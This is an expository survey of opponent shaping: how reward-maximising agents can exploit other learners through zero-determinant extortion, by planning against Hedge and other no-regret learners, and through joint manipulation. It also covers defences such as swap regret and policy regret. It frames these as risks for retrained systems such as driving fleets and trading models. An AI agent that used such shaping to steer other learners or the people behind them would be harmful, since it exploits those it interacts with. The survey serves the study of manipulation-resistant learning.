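# Whether reward-maximising agents can learn to exploit the way others learn

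## Repeated games between learners, and what counts as exploiting a learner

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. In the simplest setting, nothing else in the agent's environment learns. When several agents learn alongside each other, each learns partly from how the others behave, so an agent can gain more reward by acting in ways that change the others' later behaviour. Choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns is called opponent shaping, and an agent that does this is called a shaper. The term "opponent" includes partners as well as rivals.

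The situation arises wherever developers retrain a system on records of its dealings with others. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a fleet of autonomous cars whose data are periodically used to train the next version of the driving software. Anyone who shares the road with the fleet slightly influences that next version. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) mentions trading models and recommendation systems that a shaper might influence in future. It is an empirical question whether an agent built only to maximise reward would discover this kind of influence and use it at others' expense. Answering it requires a clear idea of what counts as exploiting a learner, which one small game can provide.

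### The game and its payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs most common in the literature, the outcomes are these (own payoff first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet round after round, so each can base its move on earlier rounds.

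Papers also use other scales, which causes confusion. Foerster and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both give −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 to a lone defector and −3 to a lone cooperator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sometimes uses 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is the same game with 3 added to every payoff. The 5/3/1/0 version is a slightly different game. In it, a player gains 2 points by moving from mutual cooperation to lone defection but loses 1 by moving from mutual defection to lone cooperation, while on the other two scales both changes are 1 point. No formula therefore converts scores between the 5/3/1/0 scale and the other two. It is safer to compare each score with the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection on its own scale.

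A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. If a player remembers only the last round, its policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first). Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move, so its probabilities are 1 for the opening and 1, 0, 1, 0 for the outcomes in that order.

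### What a naive learner does

Agents in this game usually learn in episodes, each of which is one complete run of the repeated game. They keep their policies fixed during an episode and change them between episodes. Each agent tries to increase its return, which is the sum of its rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

A policy-gradient update is the standard way to raise it. The agent plays a batch of episodes, estimates how its return would respond to a small change in each number that defines its policy, and moves every number a little in the direction of improvement. Actions that led to better returns than usual become more probable. Foerster and colleagues write the update for agent 1 as

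θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ · ∇V¹(θ¹, θ²),

where θ¹ and θ² are the two agents' policy parameters, V¹ is agent 1's expected return, δ is the step size, and the gradient ∇ is taken over θ¹ alone. The other agent's parameters enter as constants. An agent that updates in this way is a naive learner: it raises its own reward while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment, although they are changing too.

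Foerster and colleagues found that, over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended with an average reward of −1.98 per round, close to the −2 that permanent mutual defection gives. Both policies are random at the start, and a random policy is on average no more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Defecting therefore raises each agent's return, so both gradually learn to defect. Once the other side defects regardless, cooperating only lowers an agent's reward. Neither agent accounts for how its own actions affect what the other will learn.

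### Equilibrium, guarantee and commitment

One standard for judging a result like this is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. When the players meet once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that the same is true when they know how many rounds they will play. With no known last round, there are infinitely many equilibria, some of them cooperative. In *Partners or rivals?*, Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015) give the condition under which a policy with a one-round memory can sustain full cooperation. The chance of a further round must exceed the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the difference between the lone defector's payoff and the payoff for mutual defection. With payoffs of 5/3/1/0, this threshold is 2 divided by 4, or one half, and it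 is also one half on the scale that Foerster and colleagues use. Their agents weighted each further round by 0.96, so cooperative equilibria existed, but the naive learners did not find them.

A player's security level is the highest average payoff it can guarantee whatever the other player does. Here it is 1. Constant defection earns at least 1 in every round, and no policy can guarantee more, because the other player may always defect.

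A player's Stackelberg value is the most it can get by committing to a strategy first and having the other respond optimally. In a single round the value is 1, because the other player's best reply to any commitment is to defect. The value is much higher in the repeated game. The follower can get 1 by defecting, so it will not accept less. Within that limit, the best arrangement for the leader is one in which the follower always cooperates while the leader cooperates in a third of the rounds and defects in the rest. The leader then averages (3 + 5 + 5)/3 = 13/3, about 4.33, and the follower (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1. In practice the leader has to leave the follower slightly more than 1 to give it a reason to comply, so the leader can approach 13/3 but not reach it.

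This kind of commitment can arise without a promise. Hilbe and colleagues describe populations of two species, such as hosts and their symbionts, adapting to each other at different speeds. The slower species can end up in the leader's position because the faster one has already adjusted to it.

### Four abilities behind a high score

An agent can earn a high average reward over a long run of this game in several ways, which require different abilities.

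The least demanding form of exploitation is beating a policy that never changes. Against a player that always cooperates, an agent can learn by trial and error that defection earns 5, without representing the other player. A good score against fixed policies shows only this ability.

An agent may also identify the policy it currently faces, which in this game means estimating the other player's five probabilities from its moves. One version of Foerster and colleagues' agent did something similar by fitting a model of the opponent's policy to the opponent's recent behaviour. To test whether an agent has identified the policy, one can check whether its estimate predicts moves that weren't used to make it. If the estimate isn't available, one can check whether the agent treats different partners differently after seeing only a few of their moves. The agent's score is poor evidence, because an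 agent with a robust policy can do well against many partners without telling them apart.

Predicting how a policy will change is harder. An agent must forecast the other agent's policy after its next update, given the experience the other agent has just had, and the forecast must be more accurate than assuming the policy will stay the same. The agent can then prepare a best response to the predicted policy. Foerster and colleagues attribute a method of this type to earlier work by Zhang and Lesser, and note that it is limited because it treats the other agent's update as something it cannot influence.

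In opponent shaping, an agent chooses actions for the updates they will cause in another agent's policy, so that it can gain from the change, often giving up some immediate reward. A high score alone doesn't establish shaping, because the other agent may have been easy to beat from the start. An experimenter can test for shaping by running the agent against a learner that keeps updating, then against the same learner with its policy frozen at the starting point. If the agent's advantage came from shaping, it should shrink or vanish in the frozen run. The policy has to be frozen at the start because a shaper that has already led the learner to a convenient policy will continue to benefit from it after learning stops.

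An agent can change another player's next move without changing that player's policy. Tit-for-tat cooperates after its partner cooperates and defects after its partner defects, but the five probabilities that define its policy never change. An agent that gets tit-for-tat to cooperate has found a good response to a fixed policy. The distinction is harder to draw for agents with long memories, which can adapt within an episode while their parameters stay constant. To stop them from learning, an experimenter has to clear or limit their memory as well as freeze their parameters.

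### Zero-determinant extortion

The best-known demonstration that a player can profit from another's learning is older than any of the algorithms, and the player who profits does not learn. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player with a memory of one round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They named such policies zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant that becomes zero in the proof. Extortionate strategies keep the two players' surpluses over the mutual-defection payoff in a fixed, unequal ratio, which Press and Dyson call the extortion factor.

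In their worked case the factor is 3. The extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD, with its own move written first. If the other player always cooperates, only CC and DC can occur. The extorter switches to defection after CC with probability 2/13, or 4/26, and returns to cooperation after DC with probability 7/26. In the long run these two switches happen equally often, so 7/11 of the rounds are CC and 4/11 are DC. The extorter then averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, about 3.73, and the other player averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 21/11, about 1.91. Their surpluses over 1 are 30/11 and 10/11, a ratio of 3.

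The ratio holds for other opponents too, as the same kind of calculation confirms:

| Other player's policy | Extorter's average | Other player's average | Surpluses over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 and 0 |
| Cooperates at random, half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 | 1.56 and 0.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.73 and 0.91 |

The four probabilities come from a simple formula. For each outcome, the extorter's surplus over 1 minus three times the other player's surplus is −4 for CC, −13 for CD, +7 for DC and 0 for DD. Each probability is the extorter's last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, plus 1/26 of that result. This gives 1 − 4/26 = 11/13, 1 − 13/26 = 1/2, 7/26 and 0. Over a long game the extorter's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or keep falling, so these adjustments must average zero. The extorter's surplus minus three times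 the other player's must therefore average zero too. Hilbe and colleagues, building on work by Ethan Akin, prove this in general form without assuming anything about the other player's strategy. Press and Dyson show in two appendices that the other player cannot escape by using a longer memory or by varying its play from move to move.

Any increase in the other player's score therefore raises the extorter's score by three times as much, and a player that cares only about its own payoff does best by cooperating in every round. Press and Dyson tested whether a learner would come to do this by setting a fixed extorter with factor 5 against a player that took small steps up the gradient of its own score, which is in essence a naive learner. In the ten runs they plot, which differ in how easily the learner can change each of its probabilities, the learner reached full cooperation, where the extorter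 scored 3.94 and the learner 1.59. They say that many more trials ended the same way, but that they have no proof that this must always happen.

Economists could object that this is already covered by the folk theorem, a classical result on repeated games. Under that theorem, threats of permanent defection can induce a rational player to accept any feasible division that leaves it above its security level. Hilbe and colleagues concede the resemblance but reply that the folk theorem assumes players who wish to maximise their payoffs, while the enforced ratio does not. They are right about the ratio, but the extorter's income still depends on the other player learning to comply. If the other player keeps defecting, it gains nothing above the mutual-defection payoff, so the extorter's threefold share of that gain is also zero and the extorter gets only 1.

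The freezing test detects this dependence. Against a player whose policy is frozen at cooperating at random half the time, constant defection earns 3 on average and extortion only 2.56, so an agent trained against that player would have no reason to become an extorter. Once unfrozen, the player learns to defect against the constant defector, whose payoff falls to 1, while the extorter's rises to 3.73. Extortion therefore earns less than constant defection at first, and earns more only if the other player learns. However, a hand-written extorter also passes the test without having learned anything about learners. To show that an agent acquired the skill, an experimenter also has to examine how the agent arrived at its policy, for example by repeating its training against frozen opponents and checking whether the same policy appears.

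Extortion has weaknesses outside the case of one fixed extorter facing one payoff-climber. Two extorters with factor 3 would each need three times the other's surplus, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. Partly for that reason, extorters do not spread far in a population where they meet each other; *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) made the case against their stability soon after the discovery. Press and Dyson also distinguish a player that merely climbs its own payoff from one with a "theory of mind", which credits the extorter with the ability to change its strategy in response. For the second kind of player, the game becomes an ultimatum, in which it can reject the unfair share, lowering both payoffs, in the hope of a better offer. Refusing achieves nothing against an extorter whose policy is fixed.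 People do often refuse unfair shares, though *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion overtook generosity in long games against an opponent that the subjects knew to be a computer.

### Exploiting correct learning and exploiting faulty learning

An extorter takes advantage of a player's correct response to incentives. Giving in earns the player 1.91, the most it can get against the extorter's policy, while defection would earn it 1. Faster or more accurate learning would only make it comply sooner. Extortion also cannot push the player below its security level. Hilbe and colleagues show that the two players' average payoffs in this game never sum to less than 2, and since the extorter's policy makes their surpluses rise and fall together, neither surplus can be negative.

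A shaper can also exploit errors or slowness in the learning itself, which can leave the learner below its security level. Lu and colleagues trained a shaper against a naive learner over runs of 100 updates. The naive learner averaged −2.14, on the scale where constant defection guarantees −2. The shaper first rewarded cooperation until the learner had become fairly cooperative, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The learner was still cooperating at each switch to defection, because a gradient update moves a policy only part of the way to the best response. It would also average somewhat below −2 against a plain defector, because its initial cooperation would take time to fade. The evidence of exploitation is that the shaper rebuilt the learner's cooperation and then defected against it again.

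Lu and colleagues then replaced the slow, naive learner with one that saw the shaper's next policy in advance and played a near-perfect response to it, computed with a thousand gradient steps. The shaper could no longer exploit slow learning, but it still scored −0.71, better than the −1 from mutual cooperation, with a policy that was approximately zero-determinant extortion.

The shaper's own score is a poor guide to which kind has occurred. The shaper scored −0.51 against the naive learner. The Stackelberg ceiling on that scale, calculated like the 13/3 above, is −0.5, so a committed leader could have earned practically the same against a flawless follower. That follower would have kept at least its −2, whereas the naive learner scored less than that.

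## How much a planner can take from a learner in theory, and which learners prevent it

The naive learner of the previous section follows its own gradient, with no guarantee of how well it will do. Other learning algorithms are proven to earn an average payoff that approaches some benchmark, whatever the other player does. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) worked out how far this guarantee protects a learner in two-player games from a planner who understands its algorithm.

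The planner, called the optimiser, plays the same game against a learner for T rounds. If the optimiser plays a and the learner plays b, the optimiser receives u_O(a, b) and the learner receives u_L(a, b). The optimiser knows both sets of payoffs and the kind of algorithm it faces, and it can plan all T rounds in advance. The learner picks one action per round based on past payoffs. It has no policy like tit-for-tat, which makes each move depend on the other player's last one.

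The learner chooses single actions, so the relevant Stackelberg value is for a single round, in which the optimiser commits to fixed probabilities for its actions. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5/3/1/0, this value is 1, compared with 13/3 in the repeated game.

### What a no-regret learner guarantees

After the last round, one can compare the learner's total with what each single action would have earned against the same sequence of optimiser moves. The shortfall against the best of them is the learner's external regret:

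external regret = max over b of Σₜ [u_L(aₜ, b) − u_L(aₜ, bₜ)],

where aₜ and bₜ are the two players' actions in round t. A no-regret learner keeps the expected value of this sum growing more slowly than T, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero against any opponent.

A standard example is Hedge, also known as Multiplicative Weights. It tracks the total each action would have earned so far, or the action's record, and plays each action with probability proportional to exp(η × record). The step size η sets how strongly it favours the leading action. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that with a well-chosen step size, Hedge's regret per round over T rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / T), where k is the number of actions and h is the range of their payoffs. For three actions, a range of 2 and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.13.

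This guarantee prevents a no-regret learner from averaging appreciably below its security level over a long game, because the best single action in hindsight always averages at least that much. The naive learner that Lu and colleagues' shaper pushed below −2 had no such guarantee. The optimiser may still be able to gain more from a no-regret learner than from a player that simply responded optimally.

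### A floor under the optimiser's gain

The optimiser can get almost its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. It plays its Stackelberg mix in every round, shifted slightly so that the intended response is the learner's best by a clear margin. Any other response then lowers the learner's expected payoff by at least that margin. If the learner chose other responses in a constant fraction of rounds, its regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so a no-regret learner must give the intended response in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

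Deng and colleagues assume here that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no mix of its other actions does at least as well against everything the optimiser can play. Without this assumption, there may be no small shift that makes the desired response strictly best. In this argument, the optimiser presents a stationary environment and the learner finds the best response on its own.

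In constant-sum games, where whatever one player gains the other loses, an optimiser can get no more than its Stackelberg value from a no-regret learner. This is because the no-regret guarantee gives the learner at least its security level, and the Stackelberg value is exactly what remains. The optimiser can exceed that value only in games that are not constant-sum.

### A game in which the optimiser does better

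Many no-regret algorithms have a property that makes further gains possible. Let σ_b(t) be the record of action b after t rounds. An algorithm is mean-based if there is a number γ, shrinking to zero as T grows, such that whenever

σ_b(t) < σ_c(t) − γT for some other action c,

the algorithm plays b with probability at most γ. A mean-based learner thus almost always plays the action with the best cumulative record, and a payoff from the distant past counts as much as a recent one. Hedge is mean-based. So are Follow the Perturbed Leader, which adds random noise to the records and plays the highest, and EXP3, a version of Hedge for learners that observe only the payoff of the action they chose.

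Deng and colleagues give an example with two actions for the optimiser and three for the learner. With one small payoff set at 0.01, the game is as follows (optimiser's payoff first):

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser gets 2 if it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but the learner's best response to Bottom is Mid, which gives the optimiser −2. Committing to a mix of Top and Bottom does not give the optimiser a positive payoff either. If it plays Top less than half the time, the learner responds with Mid. If it plays Top with a probability p between 1/2 and about 0.99, the learner responds with Right and the optimiser averages 2 − 4p, which is at most 0. For higher p, the learner responds with Left, which gives the optimiser 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

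Now suppose that the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always plays the action with the best record. If ties go the optimiser's way, the game runs like this:

| After round | Left's record | Mid's record | Right's record | Learner's next action | Optimiser's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | Right | 0 |
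| 750 | −245 | −250 | 0 | Right | 490 |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | none | 990 |

While the optimiser plays Top, Left builds a small lead in total payoff and Mid's total falls to −500. When the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within five rounds and the learner switches to Right. Mid would now be the better response in every round, but its total needs 500 rounds to catch up, and the game ends just as it does. The optimiser averages 0.99 per round.

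The learner earned 5 points from Left during the Top rounds, lost them in the first five Bottom rounds and earned nothing afterwards. Its best single action would also have earned 0, so its external regret is zero. It also did not fall below its security level, because Right guarantees exactly 0. But it would have earned 495 points by playing Mid in the rounds in which it played Right.

This counts as shaping under the freezing test from the previous section. The plan would average −0.67 against a learner frozen at an opening policy that plays all three actions with equal probability, while playing Bottom throughout would average 0. The 500 rounds of Top benefit the planner only by changing what the learner does later.

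The theorem concerns very long games, and real algorithms shift their probabilities gradually. Over 1,000 rounds, Hedge with the step size used for Hartline's bound would split most of its play almost evenly between Left and Right during the Top phase, because the records of those two actions never differ by more than 5. By a rough calculation, the same plan would then earn the optimiser only about 0.2 per round, still above the Stackelberg value.

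### Swap regret as a defence

External regret misses the learner's mistake because it considers only the replacement of all the learner's actions by a single one. Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each action. If φ is a rule that assigns a replacement to every action, then

swap regret = max over φ of Σₜ [u_L(aₜ, φ(bₜ)) − u_L(aₜ, bₜ)].

In the example, the rule that replaces Right with Mid and leaves the other actions alone would have gained 1 point in each of 495 rounds. The learner's swap regret is 495, or about half a point per round.

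A no-swap-regret learner keeps its swap regret growing more slowly than T. Hartline describes a construction by Blum and Mansour that builds such a learner from any no-regret algorithm. It runs one copy of the algorithm for each action. Each round, the copy for a given action receives the payoffs scaled by the probability with which the learner played that action, so rounds in which that probability was high count for more. Each copy recommends probabilities for all the actions. The learner then chooses its overall probabilities so that drawing a copy with those probabilities, and then drawing an action from that copy's recommendation, gives each action its overall probability.

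In the 2-by-3 game, the copy for Right receives little data until the learner starts playing Right. Nearly all of its data then come from Bottom rounds, in which Mid earns 1 and Right earns 0, so the copy soon recommends Mid. An optimiser that kept to its plan would lose 2 points per round for most of the second half.

Deng and colleagues prove that no other plan works either. They group the rounds by the learner's action. In the group where the learner played b, b must be close to a best response to the frequencies with which the optimiser played its own actions. Otherwise, the learner would have gained a lot by replacing b with another action throughout the group, and its swap regret would be high. By the definition of the Stackelberg value, the optimiser cannot earn more than that value from any mix of actions to which b is a best response. This limit applies to every group, so it applies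 to the average over the whole game.

If the learner has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning is enough. The possible replacement rules are to always play the first action, always play the second, or swap the two. Low external regret means the learner would gain little from either of the first two rules, and the gain from swapping is the sum of those two gains, so it must also be small. In the prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret learner that chooses moves one at a time therefore holds any optimiser to an average of about 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

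### The learner's record as a state to be steered

The plan with two phases is one solution to a more general problem. A mean-based learner's next action depends almost entirely on the records of its N actions, so Deng and colleagues treat the records as a state, a point in N-dimensional space that starts at zero. The space divides into N regions according to which action has the highest record. A plan is a list of steps, each of which tells the optimiser to play a mix α for a fraction τ of the game. A step moves the state by

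τ · (u_L(α, b₁), …, u_L(α, b_N)),

and while the state is in the region of action b, the step earns the optimiser τ · u_O(α, b). The optimiser looks for the path with the highest total.

In the repeated game, an optimiser with a plan fixed in advance can get arbitrarily close to the best value over all such paths against every mean-based learner, and no such plan can guarantee more against all of them. The search for the best path is easier because only the differences between records matter, which removes one dimension, and because consecutive steps within a region can merge into one, as the 500 rounds of Top and the first five of Bottom could in the example. A path that returns to its starting point can also repeat for as long as the game lasts. Deng and colleagues conjecture that the best plan needs at most N steps, taken either once from the origin or as a cycle that returns to its starting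 point or to a larger multiple of it. They left open how to compute the best plan.

An optimiser that solves this problem has the two most demanding abilities described in the previous section. It predicts how the learner's policy will change and chooses its actions to alter that change. It needs very little information about how the learner works internally, because the same plan works against Hedge and every other mean-based algorithm.

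### How hard a good plan is to find

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, showed that there is no efficient general method for planning near-optimally against a learner, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt). Their learner uses Hedge with a step size of 1/T^(1−α), where T is the number of rounds and α is a constant above 0 and at most 1. The optimiser knows the step size and both players' complete payoff tables, so it could compute the learner's response to any plan exactly. Each player may have up to T^β actions, for a constant β in the same range, so the game can grow with the number of rounds. Under these assumptions, if P ≠ NP, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in T can always find a sequence of actions whose total payoff is within cT of the best possible, for some constant c above 0.

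The proof encodes a travelling-salesman problem in the payoffs, with the optimiser's actions standing for roads between cities, so an efficient method for finding near-optimal plans would also find near-optimal tours. Assos and others had earlier shown only that it is hard to find plans within a constant number of points of the best, and they assumed a learner that always plays the action with the best record, which is not a no-regret algorithm. The newer theorem covers a widely used no-regret algorithm and shows that the problem is still hard when the plan may fall short of the best by an amount that grows with the length of the game.

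The theorem is still a worst-case result, so it does not apply to a small fixed game such as the 2-by-3 example. Assos and colleagues list efficient methods for games in which each player has two actions, for learners with a small bounded memory, and for structured settings such as contracts and auctions. The proof also relies on a fact about the last thousandth or so of a tour's value, so it does not rule out efficient plans that capture most of the available gain. In a two-player game, the optimiser's Stackelberg value is easy to find, because Hartline's formulation requires only one linear program for each of the learner's actions. An agent that learns by trial and error needs only a profitable plan, not a nearly optimal one, so the theorem gives little reason to expect such agents to fail at exploiting learners.

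### Slow convergence and richer games

Minimising swap regret protects a learner only once the regret is low. Hartline shows that the optimiser's average payoff is at most the Stackelberg value plus C times the learner's swap regret per round, where C depends on the game and can be arbitrarily large.

He illustrates this with a game in which the optimiser earns 1 if it plays Up while the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns a small amount ε if it plays Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner's best response to any use of Up is Right. But the learner loses only ε by playing Left against Up. If ε is 0.01, a learner with a swap regret of 0.005 per round may be playing Left half the time, which gives the optimiser 0.5 per round. For Hedge with the swap-regret construction, Hartline gives a bound of 2h√(k ln k / T). With two actions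 and an algorithm set up for payoffs between 0 and 1, this bound reaches 0.005 only after about 220,000 rounds. The learner's regret may be lower than the bound, but this is not guaranteed.

The theorem of Deng and colleagues also covers only games in which both players know the payoffs and each chooses one action at the same time. In a Bayesian game, a player has private information, such as what an item is worth to it. In an extensive-form game, the players make several moves in turn. A strategy in these games is a plan for every value or situation that might arise, so a learner could have improved parts of its behaviour in more ways. Hartline notes that preventing manipulation in these games requires stronger conditions than low swap regret.

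*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) describes the progress on this. Mansour and others proposed a condition called polytope swap regret for Bayesian and related games. Arunachaleswaran and others later showed that another condition, profile swap regret, is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation in a broad class of games, and found efficient algorithms that achieve it. This matters for the agents in the previous section, which learn whole policies from one episode to the next. A complete run of the iterated prisoner's dilemma is an extensive-form game, so a guarantee about single moves does not carry over to these agents.

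### Two learners manipulated together

Collina and colleagues studied several learners that face one optimiser, such as sellers using pricing algorithms on a marketplace with a single owner. The learners are jointly manipulable if the optimiser can earn appreciably more by varying its play over time than by keeping to any fixed mix. Low swap regret prevents this when there is one learner, but when there are two, the optimiser can still gain even if both have low swap regret.

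In their example, each of three players chooses 0 or 1. A learner earns 1 if it matches the optimiser. The optimiser earns 1 if the two learners differ from each other. Both learners use Hedge with Blum and Mansour's construction and a step size of 1/√T. They observe the same optimiser moves, so they always have the same probability p of playing 1, but they draw their actions independently. They differ with probability

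2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)²,

which is highest when p is 1/2.

If the optimiser alternates between 0 and 1, the counts of its two actions never differ by more than one. The learners' probabilities stay very close to 1/2, and the optimiser averages at least 1/2 − 1/(8T). If it tosses a fair coin instead, the two counts typically differ by around √t after t tosses. With this step size, such a difference moves both learners noticeably to the same side, so they agree more often, which lowers the optimiser's payoff. A biased coin moves them further. Every fixed mix therefore earns less per round than alternating does, and the gap does not shrink to zero as the game gets longer.

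The proof establishes a gap of only about 0.00001 per round. For a fair coin the real gap is larger, roughly 0.016 by an approximation that treats p as close to 1/2. The example proves that individual guarantees do not imply a joint one, but the learners in it are no worse off, since each matches the optimiser about half the time whether the optimiser alternates or tosses a fair coin.

Collina and colleagues also construct algorithms that prevent joint manipulation and give each learner low swap regret. The learners must follow a common protocol and compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game in every round. Heavy computation is unavoidable in general, because algorithms with these guarantees that were efficient in every game would provide an efficient way to approximate Nash equilibria, and complexity theorists think none exists. Learners that shared private random numbers could act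 as one player, reducing the problem to the simpler case of a single learner. But competing sellers may not trust each other enough to share these numbers, and regulation often restricts what they can share.

### When being manipulable benefits both sides

A learner can be worse off if it is impossible to manipulate. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) cites work on contracts by Guruganesh and others in which both sides do better if the learner runs a manipulable no-regret algorithm.

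Two changes to the 2-by-3 game have the same effect. In the changed game, the learner gets 0.2 instead of 0 for playing Right against Bottom, and the optimiser loses 3 instead of 2 when the learner plays Right against Top. The optimiser's best commitment is now to play Top nearly all the time. The learner responds with Left, so the optimiser gets 0 and the learner gets at most 0.01. A no-swap-regret learner limits both players to about these payoffs.

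Against a learner that always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far, the optimiser can play Top for 450 rounds and then Bottom for 550. The learner switches to Right after four Bottom rounds and stays there, because Mid's total reaches only 100 by the end, compared with 110 for Right. The optimiser averages 1.09 per round and the learner 0.11. Both players benefit when they play Bottom and Right, but a learner with low swap regret would switch from Right to Mid.

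The best algorithm for the learner therefore depends on what the optimiser wants, which the learner may not know. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare algorithms across all possible optimisers, assuming that each optimiser chooses its best plan against the learner's algorithm. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if, ignoring differences that vanish in long games, the learner does at least as well with it against every optimiser and better against at least one. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

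"Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games" shows that Hedge and a large family of related algorithms are dominated in many games, meaning that some other algorithm does at least as well against every optimiser and better against some. Every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal, but so are infinitely many others. The proof represents each algorithm by its menu, the set of long-run frequencies of action pairs that an optimiser can bring about against it. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, and it lies inside the menu of every no-regret algorithm, so among no-regret algorithms they leave an optimiser the fewest options.

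A no-regret algorithm whose menu has flat sides is Pareto-optimal exactly when its menu and the no-swap-regret menu have the same worst outcomes for the learner. A designer can thus start from the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that would be good for the learner if its guess about the optimiser is right, as long as they don't make the worst case worse. The results concern two-player games with simultaneous moves, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues leave Bayesian and extensive-form games open.

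### What ordinary regret leaves out

External regret and swap regret both hold the optimiser's moves fixed and change only the learner's. In a real interaction, the optimiser would often have responded differently if the learner had moved differently. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two tit-for-tat players. The payoffs are the 5/3/1/0 scale divided by five, so mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection 0.2.

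Each player cooperates in all 1,000 rounds and earns 600. External regret compares this with the 1,000 the player would have earned by defecting every round against the other player's recorded cooperations. Each player's regret is therefore 400, and it grows in proportion to the length of the game. But a tit-for-tat partner would have answered the first defection with defection, so a constant defector would have earned 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other 999, or 200.8 in total. Two players that minimise external regret in this game end up in mutual defection, earning 0.2 each per round.

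The difference also explains why a no-regret learner that chooses single moves does not give in to zero-determinant extortion. The learner in Press and Dyson's trials came to cooperate fully because it adjusted a whole policy, so the extorter's reactions affected what it learned.

Policy regret corrects the comparison by including how the other player would have reacted to the alternative. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) found that in some settings any sequence of play that does well on policy regret must do badly on external regret, and vice versa. They also found that this conflict disappears in games where the opponent uses an algorithm from the same broad class. In those games, play with no external regret also has no policy regret, but play with no policy regret can still have external regret. Liu and colleagues object that this version of policy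 regret compares the learner only with constant actions and assumes that the opponent's behaviour hardly depends on recent moves. Neither restriction suits tit-for-tat, which depends only on the last move.

Their own measure, Repeated Policy Regret, removes both restrictions. Written in payoffs (they use losses), it is

max over π̂ of J(π̂, π₋) − J(π, π₋),

where J is the learner's expected total, π is the strategy it used and π̂ is an alternative. The term π₋ stands for the other players' strategies, which are rules for responding to the history of play, not lists of moves. Changing π to π̂ therefore changes the history and everything the others do in response. The alternative may itself respond to history and vary over time.

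A learner can keep this kind of regret low only if the alternative strategies do not change too quickly over time and neither they nor the opponents have perfect memory. For example, an opponent might cooperate for ever if the learner's first move was cooperation, and otherwise defect for ever. A learner that opened with defection could never recover, and it had no way of finding this out beforehand. Liu and colleagues therefore assume memories in which the influence of old moves fades exponentially.

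With that assumption, regret per round vanishes if the learner has access to a routine for solving optimisation problems that may be intractable. A second algorithm works without such a routine, provided the opponents change their strategies slowly. If all players keep this regret low, their play yields an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game, which can include cooperation. Simulations of the stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by cooperating but risk a low payoff if only one does, tested a simplified version of the measure that considers changing the strategy in only one round at a time. Players that minimised it reached more cooperative outcomes with higher payoffs.

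## Opponent modelling: from predicting behaviour to predicting change

The planners in the previous section knew their opponent's algorithm before the game began. An agent facing an unfamiliar opponent can only observe its behaviour. Opponent modelling means using that behaviour to estimate the opponent's policy, goals or way of changing. Most opponent models describe what the other agent does now, and far fewer describe how it will change.

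### What an opponent model contains

According to the survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an opponent model generally takes a sequence of past interactions and outputs probabilities for the opponent's next action. The agent then derives its own policy from the model. The input may cover everything the opponent saw and did, or only what the agent saw and did and the rewards it received.

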